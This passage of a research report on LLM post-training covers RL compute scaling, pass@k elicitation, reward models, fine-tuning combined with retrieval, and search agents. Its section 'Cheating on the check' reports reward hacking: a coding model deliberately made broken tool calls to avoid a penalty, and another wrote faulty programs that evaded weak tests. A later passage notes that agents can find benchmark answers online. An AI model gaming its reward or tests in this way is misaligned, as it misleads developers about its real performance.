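| o1, inference | 100 times | 20% to 80% | 100 times |
| o1, reinforcement learning | 100 times | 33% to 66% | about 4,300 times |
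| o1 and o3, reinforcement learning | 10,000 times | 26% to 88% | about 7,400 times |

Ord rounds the last two results to 10,000. With that rounding, reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same gain. Two other comparisons are consistent with this. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o3 matched o1's scores with about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on tests of programming and science. That would fit another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, but Ord infers the increase from the pattern and has no figure for it.

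A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, from 1 to 10 percent of the pretraining compute, raises total training compute by only 9 percent. But a chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Another tenfold increase from there would make the total 5.5 times as large. Ord concluded that one or two more jumps might be possible with little extra compute and that later gains would mostly require longer reasoning, which users pay for with every question.

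Epoch AI's reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026), accepts that much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes through longer answers, but calls the data behind the factor of 10,000 thin. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes of the original o1 chart, and the slopes depend on a few data points. Ord's November version reproduces a later copy of the chart with relative numbers on those axes, which confirms the hundredfold range but adds no data points.

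A more important objection is that the slope can change. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, performance rose more than twice as steeply with the best method as with ordinary GRPO, though at much lower compute than OpenAI used. Doubling the slope halves the number of tenfold increases in compute needed for the same gain, so a factor of 10,000 becomes 100 and the disadvantage against inference disappears. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI had little reason to save compute on its first reasoning models and has probably improved its methods and training tasks since.

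Longer reasoning also gets cheaper. To reach about 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed 5 million that December. Even with GPT-5.2's higher price per token, the cost fell about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of reaching a given score generally falls 5 to 10 times a year, but cautions that small models trained to imitate larger ones may do better on benchmarks than in real use.

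Ord's readings are good evidence that OpenAI's first reasoning models needed a lot of extra training for each gain, but weak evidence about later models, because a modest change in the slope changes the result a hundredfold. Both sides agree that the compute spent on reinforcement learning could not keep growing much faster than total compute once it took up a large part of the budget.

### Teaching or elicitation

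If reinforcement learning only brings out what a base model can already do, its ceiling may depend mostly on pretraining. Researchers test this with pass@$k$, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. For a problem it solves with probability $p$ each time, the chance is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

*DeepSeekMath* contained an early sign of elicitation. Reinforcement learning made the model's most common answer right more often, but did not raise pass@$k$. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with their trained versions across several model families, sizes and algorithms. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with many attempts the base models caught up and sometimes solved more problems. The researchers concluded that the trained models' reasoning was already present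 in the base models.

Training can raise a model's average score on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve in many attempts. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 30 percent of attempts and another in 2 percent. After training, it solves the first in 90 percent of attempts and never solves the second. Its average score with one attempt rises from 16 to 45 percent. With 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only the first.

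Longer training produced a different result in ProRL, a 2025 experiment that Khatri and colleagues describe. ProRL trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours, and reported solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities. The run used several techniques to keep training stable, including resetting the policy from time to time.

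Evidence from 2026 supports parts of both positions. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen and Gemma models and gave them up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Most often, especially in mathematics, training raised the score with one attempt and lowered it with 1,024. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, training Qwen on mathematics raised its score from 3.8 to 9.9 percent with one attempt and from 34 to 51 percent with 1,024. Adding programming problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change on one programming test.

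They also compared the strategies Qwen used in 16 answers per question before training and 16 after. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7 percent of the trained model's answers used a strategy that had not appeared in the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On one programming problem, every base model answer compared all pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's 16 answers used a faster binary search. The strategy may not have been new to the model, because a strategy that the base model uses 5 percent of the time has a 44 percent chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

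Chess allows a closer look because researchers can calculate the probability a model gives to every legal move. On easy puzzles, Shen, Li and colleagues found that reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves the model already favoured. On hard puzzles, it sometimes lifted a correct move from a probability below 5 percent into the model's top three. It also strengthened wrong moves, which helps explain why the larger models gained little when they had 16 attempts.

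GRPO has nothing to reinforce when every answer a model gives to a problem is wrong. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that this limits standard training to problems the base model can already solve, and that a suitable sequence of problems can extend that range. After learning easier problems, a model may begin to solve some harder ones and can then learn from those correct answers.

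Many-attempt scores can also overstate a base model's ability. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64 percent of the time. Cheng and colleagues cite work in which counting only answers with correct reasoning changed the comparison.

The evidence fits the view that training draws out abilities the model already has better than the view that it teaches entirely new ones, at least in short training runs on mathematics. But drawing out existing abilities can be very useful. An employee who needs a date asks the model once, and couldn't pick the right one from 1,024 answers. If training raises the chance of a correct answer from 1 percent to 80 percent, the employee benefits just as much whether or not the model already had the ability.

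### What this says about human and AI raters

The success of verifiable rewards shows that reinforcement learning can bring large gains when the reward stays accurate, but not that feedback from people or models can do the same. DeepSeek used both kinds of reward to train its final R1 model. After a first round of fine-tuning, it ran a stage of reinforcement learning focused on reasoning. The last stage kept the automatic checks and, for the final 400 of its 1,700 steps, added general requests and a reward model trained on 66,000 comparisons judged by the AI model DeepSeek-V3.

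| Point in training | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating (programming contests) | AlpacaEval 2.0 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reasoning stage | 59.0 | 1534 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| After it | 74.0 | 1687 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| Before the last stage | 78.1 | 1746 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| After it | 79.8 | 2029 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

AlpacaEval and ArenaHard use a model to judge which answers are better. The reasoning stage raised the mathematics score by 15 points and hardly changed the judged scores overall. The judged scores rose in the last stage, with little change in mathematics. Each reward mainly improved what it measured. The ArenaHard gain may also overstate the improvement, because DeepSeek had collected its comparisons using that test's prompt format.

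DeepSeek kept the preference stage short because longer training against the reward model could lead the policy to exploit it. For tasks such as writing, it relied on human-checked examples and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. ByteDance had also found that training with automatic checks kept raising scores for longer than training with learned preferences. Hou and colleagues got small gains from a learned reward model, which is consistent with these results, but their starting model and training differed too much from DeepSeek's for a fair comparison.

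Training on mathematics also does not reliably improve performance on other tasks. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen and Gemma on the same mathematics problems, and on many tests outside mathematics one model improved while the other got worse.

### How far checks reach

*A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 150 studies and sorts training data by what a developer can check. A program can compare an answer with the correct one, run code or verify a formal proof. It can also check the result of a task in a simulated environment, such as whether an agent changed the right file or completed a booking on a website. Medical advice, factual accuracy and safety usually need a judge, often with a rubric.

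Much of a legal department's work is only partly checkable. A program can check a date, or whether an agent saved the notice letter in the folder for the Leeds warehouse. If the lawyers have recorded the notice periods of 3,000 contracts, it can check an agent's answers against them. No program can settle whether the company should leave the warehouse, or whether a vague amendment covers it.

Where exact rules would not work, developers can extend automatic checks by having a model compare an answer with a reference, as DeepSeek did for some of its later training examples. But the comparison is only as reliable as the model that makes it. Simulated tasks are limited by time. In early 2025 DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each test took so long to run. Epoch AI notes that much of the industry's effort since o3 has gone into extending the method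 beyond mathematics and programming.

### Cheating on the check

A check can also be wrong. According to Li and colleagues, rules may reject a correct answer in an unexpected form, such as "25/9/27" when the program accepts only dates with the month in words. A model used as a checker can respond to superficial cues, and some models in training learn to produce those cues. A program that passes every test may still fail on other inputs. Even careful human labels contain mistakes. *DeepSeekMath* reports errors in about 20 percent of the labels in PRM800K, a set of 800,000 judgements on steps of mathematical reasoning.

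Wrong answers that pass an automatic check do the most damage on hard problems. Suppose a check accepts every correct answer and 5 percent of wrong ones. If the model is right half the time, about 5 percent of the answers it gets rewarded for are wrong. If it is right only 1 percent of the time, 83 percent of them are wrong. GRPO makes this worse, because a lone success in a group of eight gets the largest advantage, whether the model solved the problem or exploited a flaw in the check. Hard problems, from which a model could learn the most, therefore need the strictest checks.

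Developers do find such flaws in automatic checks. Cursor's coding model deliberately made broken tool calls to escape a penalty, exploiting a rule in the program that calculated its reward. Wen and colleagues based a programming model's reward on only the two easiest tests, and the model learned to write faulty programs that were harder to catch.

The lease exercise could fail just as easily. If nine in ten of the invented leases require six months' notice, a model can score 90 percent by subtracting six months from every end date without reading the notice clause. The company would catch this only by testing the model on leases with other notice periods.

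## What happens when the routes are combined

Fine-tuning, retrieval and feedback could together produce a tenfold gain if each improved a model about 2.15 times and the gains multiplied. Fang and colleagues measured an 11-fold compute-equivalent gain, but they combined retrieval with repeated answering, not with training. Whether the gains from the three routes would multiply depends on which errors each one removes.

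### When gains multiply

Suppose each of three routes, used alone, removes a share $r$ of a model's errors. With $r$ at 30 percent, each route alone reduces errors 1.4-fold. The result of using all three depends on how far they fix the same errors:

| Overlap between the routes | Share of errors left | With $r = 30\%$ | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| They fix entirely different errors | $1-3r$ | 10% | 10 times |
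| Each removes the same share of whatever the others leave | $(1-r)^3$ | 34% | 2.9 times |
| They all fix the same errors | $1-r$ | 70% | 1.4 times |

The gains multiply only in the middle row. Routes that fix entirely different errors reduce the total by more than multiplying would, so three small gains can add up to a large one. But three routes that each halve the errors must fix some of the same ones, because otherwise the first two would already have fixed them all.

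An invented example shows how this could work for the lease chatbot. It starts with 100 wrong answers, each with a single cause:

| Cause of the error | Model alone | Retrieval only | Fine-tuning only | Feedback only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model has not seen the clause | 50 | 5 | 50 | 50 | 5 |
| The answer lacks something the lawyers require | 20 | 20 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| The model guesses when the lease is unclear | 20 | 20 | 20 | 4 | 4 |
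| The scan of the lease is illegible | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 55 | 82 | 69 | 21 |
| Reduction in errors | | 1.8 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 4.8 times |

Combining the three routes reduces errors by more than a factor of 3.2, the product of their separate reductions, mainly because only retrieval can supply a missing clause. Fine-tuning adds little because feedback already fixes most of the same errors. Retrieval and feedback alone would leave 24 errors. The illegible scans limit any combination of the three to a tenfold gain.

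One route can also interfere with another. Suppose the company fine-tunes on questions and answers without including the leases, and the model learns to answer from memory. If it then fails to use the retrieved clause in 15 cases that retrieval had fixed, the total number of errors rises from 21 to 36, and the company would have done better without fine-tuning.

Answers often have more than one fault. If an answer gives the wrong notice period and is in the wrong form, neither retrieval nor fine-tuning alone will make it right. Testing each route separately can therefore understate what the two achieve together.

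### OpenAI's Icelandic test

In the Icelandic test mentioned earlier, from the GPT-4 era, one route interfered with another. For its guide to accuracy, OpenAI had models correct mistakes in Icelandic sentences while changing as few words as possible. It scored the answers with BLEU, which measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how many short word sequences an answer shares with a reference text.

| Method | BLEU score | Distance from 100 |
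|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, instructions only | 62 | 38 |
| GPT-4, three examples in the prompt | 70 | 30 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned on 1,000 examples | 78 | 22 |
| GPT-4, fine-tuned on 1,000 examples | 87 | 13 |
| The same fine-tuned GPT-4, with retrieved examples | 83 | 17 |

Fine-tuning cut GPT-4's distance from a perfect score 2.9-fold, and adding retrieval reduced that gain to 2.2-fold. (BLEU is only a rough guide to errors, since a good correction can differ from the reference.)

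The search system drew on another 1,000 example sentences, not a grammar or a dictionary, and OpenAI concluded that these sentences were just noise to the fine-tuned model.

The form of the prompts may also have contributed. In the training example that the guide prints, the prompt contains only the instruction and one faulty sentence, so the fine-tuned model had probably never been trained on prompts that included retrieved examples. The guide advises developers to include retrieved text in the training data if the system will use retrieval.

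The same guide calls fine-tuning and retrieval "additive, not exclusive". It compares fine-tuning to attending classes for six months before an exam, and retrieval to having the textbook in the exam room. The guide recommends using both for tasks with both kinds of problem, which is consistent with the Icelandic result. GPT-4 already knew enough Icelandic and needed only fine-tuning, while the lease chatbot also needs retrieval to find the notice period for Leeds.

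### Fine-tuning and retrieval on the same questions

*Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023) tested whether three models with 7 billion parameters learned facts better from further training on Wikipedia articles or from passages that a search system fetched from the same articles. One set of questions came from five MMLU subjects, such as anatomy and astronomy. The other had 910 questions about events in the United States between August and November 2023, after the models' training data ended. All the questions were multiple-choice, and guessing on the second set would score 25 percent.

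The MMLU figures below average the ten results for each model. For recent events, the fine-tuned models trained on ten paraphrases of each passage.

| Questions | Model | Neither | Fine-tuning | Retrieval | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU subjects | Mistral | 62.2% | 63.7% | 68.5% | 67.6% |
| MMLU subjects | Llama 2 | 41.9% | 44.5% | 47.8% | 48.2% |
| MMLU subjects | Orca 2 | 57.8% | 58.2% | 64.0% | 62.3% |
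| Recent events | Mistral | 48.1% | 58.8% | 87.5% | 83.0% |
| Recent events | Llama 2 | 35.3% | 39.2% | 58.5% | 52.0% |
| Recent events | Orca 2 | 45.6% | 56.6% | 87.6% | 82.6% |

On recent events, retrieval alone reduced Mistral's errors 4.2-fold, but retrieval with fine-tuning reduced them only 3.1-fold. Fine-tuning without the paraphrases was worse still. It lowered Llama 2's accuracy to 21.9 percent, and adding retrieval raised that to only 32.6 percent. The models learned more as paraphrases were added, which fits Kelvin Guu's remark that a fact has to appear often enough in the training text for a model to learn it.

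These tests suited retrieval. GPT-4 wrote the questions about recent events using passages in the datastore, so each question had a matching passage. The MMLU results also use the number of passages that worked best in each case. The fine-tuning only continued the models' pretraining on raw text, so it didn't train them to answer questions from a passage. Ovadia and colleagues suggest that it may have made them lose some of their other skills.

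*RAG vs Fine-tuning* (Balaguer, Benara and colleagues, 2024) reports a better result from fine-tuning models on questions and answers generated from agricultural documents. Fine-tuning raised accuracy by more than 6 percentage points and retrieval raised it by another 5, so the gains did add up here. The fine-tuned model also used information about other regions when answering a question about one place. In one experiment, this raised the similarity of its answers to the reference answers from 47 to 72 percent.

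A newer comparison used a company's own documents, as the lease chatbot would. In *Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications*, Sturm, Pichlmeier and colleagues (2026) tested two GPT-4o models and two Llama 3 models on BMW's car manuals. They also tested the GPT models on BMW's records of vehicle defects. They fine-tuned the models on more than 10,000 questions and answers from each source. Retrieval consistently beat fine-tuning. On the manuals, adding fine-tuning to retrieval made no detectable difference to the accuracy of either Llama model.

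Fine-tuning did make the answers shorter. The larger Llama model averaged 88 tokens per answer with retrieval alone and 22 with both methods. The reference answers averaged 15 tokens, so the model had learned their style. A company that wants correct answers in a fixed form could benefit from both methods, even if fine-tuning doesn't raise scores on an accuracy test. GPT-4o wrote the questions and judged the answers, which may have favoured the GPT models but should matter less when comparing methods on the same Llama model.

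Training can also teach a model to use retrieved documents. *RAFT*, a method described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), puts the relevant document and several irrelevant ones into each training prompt. The model learns to quote the relevant document in its reasoning before answering. For the lease chatbot, a training prompt could contain the Leeds lease and four leases for other warehouses. This is meant to stop the model from ignoring the clause or taking the notice period from the wrong lease.

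A developer can also fine-tune the embedding model so that the search finds better passages. *A Comparison of Independent and Joint Fine-tuning Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Lawton, Samuel and colleagues, 2025) compares training the embedding model and the language model separately, together, and in two phases. All the strategies improved the answers about equally, but they needed very different amounts of computation. A developer can therefore choose the one that needs the least computation among those that suit the available data.

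### A model that learns to search

In all of these systems, a program searches once and the model reads the results. Reinforcement learning can instead train the model to run the searches itself, which joins retrieval and feedback more closely than any of the combinations above. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models this way in *Search-R1*.

The model writes out its reasoning and can put a search query between two special markers. A program then pauses the model, runs the query on a copy of Wikipedia and inserts the three best passages. After reading them, the model searches again or answers, with a limit of four actions per question.

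One question asks for the city and state where the singer with a perfume called "Curious" was born. A model trained by reinforcement learning without search guessed that the singer was Beyoncé and answered "Houston". The model trained to search started by looking up the perfume and found that it was Britney Spears's. It then searched for her birthplace and found McComb, Mississippi. After a third search to check where McComb is, it gave the right answer. The question doesn't name Spears, so a system that searches only once would probably miss the passage about her birth.

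As in mathematics, the reward is 1 if the final answer matches the reference exactly and 0 otherwise. Nobody scores the queries, so a useful query becomes more likely only because correct answers tend to follow it. The training program skips the retrieved passages when it updates the weights, since the model didn't write them. When the program included them, the 7-billion-parameter model's average score was 34.3 percent instead of 43.1 percent.

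These are the average scores on seven sets of questions. The models trained by reinforcement learning started as base models.

| Method | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 13.4% | 18.1% | 22.7% |
| Fine-tuning on answers | 17.6% | 20.7% | 25.0% |
| One fixed search | 27.0% | 30.4% | 28.1% |
| Reinforcement learning without search | 22.9% | 27.6% | 35.7% |
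| Search-R1 | 30.3% | 43.1% | 47.9% |

The 7-billion-parameter version of Search-R1 answered about 40 percent more questions correctly than a model of the same size with one fixed search, but made only 18 percent fewer errors. The advantage was largest on questions that required several facts. On MuSiQue, a set of such questions, the score rose from 5.8 to 19.6 percent.

The results also let us test whether the gains multiply. For the 7-billion-parameter model, fixed retrieval alone reduced errors by a factor of 1.18 and reinforcement learning alone by 1.13, which predicts a combined factor of 1.33. Search-R1 achieved 1.44. The largest model also exceeded its predicted factor, with 1.48 instead of 1.29, but the smallest fell short, with 1.24 instead of 1.33. The two larger models presumably beat the prediction because they learned to run searches that a fixed system never runs. Jin and colleagues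 did not train a model by reinforcement learning to read the results of a single fixed search, so it remains unclear how much of the gain came from searching repeatedly and how much from reading the passages better.

Letting an untrained model decide when to search did not work nearly as well. Two methods that only prompted the 7-billion-parameter model to do so scored 20.6 and 23.9 percent, while a single fixed search scored 30.4 percent. *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (2026) likewise found that letting the model direct the search was not generally better than using a well-tuned fixed system and cost up to 3.6 times as much.

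### The research agents of 2026

Newer search agents work on much harder questions and may call their tools hundreds of times for a single answer. *Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) trained a Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion parameters to do this kind of search, first by fine-tuning it on examples of long searches and then with reinforcement learning. The paper's main test, BrowseComp, consists of questions about obscure facts that take persistent browsing to find.

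| Test | Before training | After fine-tuning | After ordinary reinforcement learning | After adapted reinforcement learning | Overall reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 18.3% | 55.5% | 47.0% | 61.6% | 2.1 times |
| BrowseComp-ZH (Chinese) | 32.1% | 59.5% | 51.2% | 64.0% | 1.9 times |
| Seal-0 (conflicting sources) | 28.8% | 34.2% | 41.4% | 50.0% | 1.4 times |
| xbench-DeepSearch (Chinese) | 36.0% | 44.0% | 47.0% | 50.0% | 1.3 times |
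| GAIA, text questions only | 60.2% | 63.1% | 66.0% | 75.7% | 1.6 times |

The model could already search the web before this training, so these gains come on top of retrieval. Fine-tuning contributed most on BrowseComp, and reinforcement learning contributed most on Seal-0 and GAIA.

Ordinary reinforcement learning made the agent worse on both BrowseComp tests, because long searches overflowed its context window. Pang and colleagues therefore had the model summarise its progress whenever the window filled and continue from the summary. This raised the BrowseComp score to 55.0 percent, about where it had been before reinforcement learning.

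The remaining problem was how the training program weighted the pieces of a search. Each summary splits the search into fragments, and averaging over each fragment separately gives too much weight to short ones. If one fragment has 1,000 tokens and another 9,000, each token in the first counts nine times as much. Pang and colleagues corrected this by multiplying the advantage $A$ of the whole search by each fragment's share of its tokens:

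$$A_k = \frac{L_k}{L}\,A$$

Here $L_k$ is the length of fragment $k$ and $L$ is the total length, counting only the tokens the model wrote while searching. The score rose to 61.6 percent with this correction and with the program comparing old and new probabilities over whole fragments. So combining feedback with retrieval required changes to the training method that neither needed alone.

The finished agent beat Gemini 3 Pro's reported 59.2 percent on BrowseComp, but not GPT-5.2's 65.8 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 83.4. These comparisons are rough because developers test their models under different conditions. Agents can also find the test's answers online. One rival agent's score fell from 63.4 to 58.3 percent when Pang and colleagues blocked the pages containing the answers. Without searching, GPT-5.5 answered up to 28 percent of the questions. A strong model may therefore search partly to check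 its own guess, in which case its score overstates how much searching helped.

A weaker model gained far less. *CAFE* (2026) tested a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters on BrowseComp-Plus, a version of the test with a fixed collection of documents. The model answered 4.4 percent of the questions exactly right before training, 5.3 percent after fine-tuning and 6.8 percent after reinforcement learning with GRPO. A method that also trains on feedback about the whole search reached 7.7 percent. That is 1.75 times as many correct answers as before training, but only about 3 percent fewer errors. The training questions were much easier than the test questions, so the difference from *Glasseek* is due to the training data as well as the base model.

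### Better post-training on the same base

Developers of general models combine many kinds of training, and they sometimes release a better version without building a new base model. These releases show roughly how much combined post-training can improve a model.

Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, improved its small open model OLMoE Instruct this way. According to Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, the second version raised the average score on Ai2's post-training tests from 35 to 48 while leaving most of the pretraining unchanged. If 100 is a perfect score, the shortfall fell from 65 points to 52, a 1.25-fold reduction. The methods the post lists include training on high-quality text at the end of pretraining, as well as fine-tuning, preference training and verifiable rewards, so the three routes alone may not account for all 13 points.

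The frontier model Grok 4.6 had a smaller gain. It scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which Cursor describes as a composite of nine benchmarks, while Grok 4.5 scored 56. xAI says it gave Grok 4.6 a longer supplemental training run than Grok 4.5, with selected model-generated data for reasoning and high-quality engineering data. According to xAI's model card, this training also included anonymised data from people's work in Cursor.

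This description suggests that both versions share a base model, and Cursor announced a new, larger base only with the next version, Grok 4.7. Grok 4.6 rose five points on the index to draw level with GPT-5.6 Sol, which matters commercially but is far from a tenfold improvement. Because xAI changed several kinds of data together, the scores can't show what the users' data contributed.

Both examples start from a model that had already been post-trained, so they measure only part of the gain from the combined methods. A comparison with the base model would show a larger gain, as the comparison of InstructGPT with GPT-3 did.

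SaferAI, an organisation that works on risk assessments for AI, tried to forecast how much such packages will add over time. Two of its researchers, Eli and Joel, extended the 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues. They called their results "very rough estimates", warned that the work involved a lot of guesswork, and concluded that the existing data were insufficient for a good forecast. One of their priorities for new experiments was finding out how well different techniques combine.

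They wanted the forecast because a model's abilities can keep growing after its release. Someone who downloads or steals the weights can keep applying new techniques to them for years, so a risk assessment that covers only the original model may underestimate the risk.
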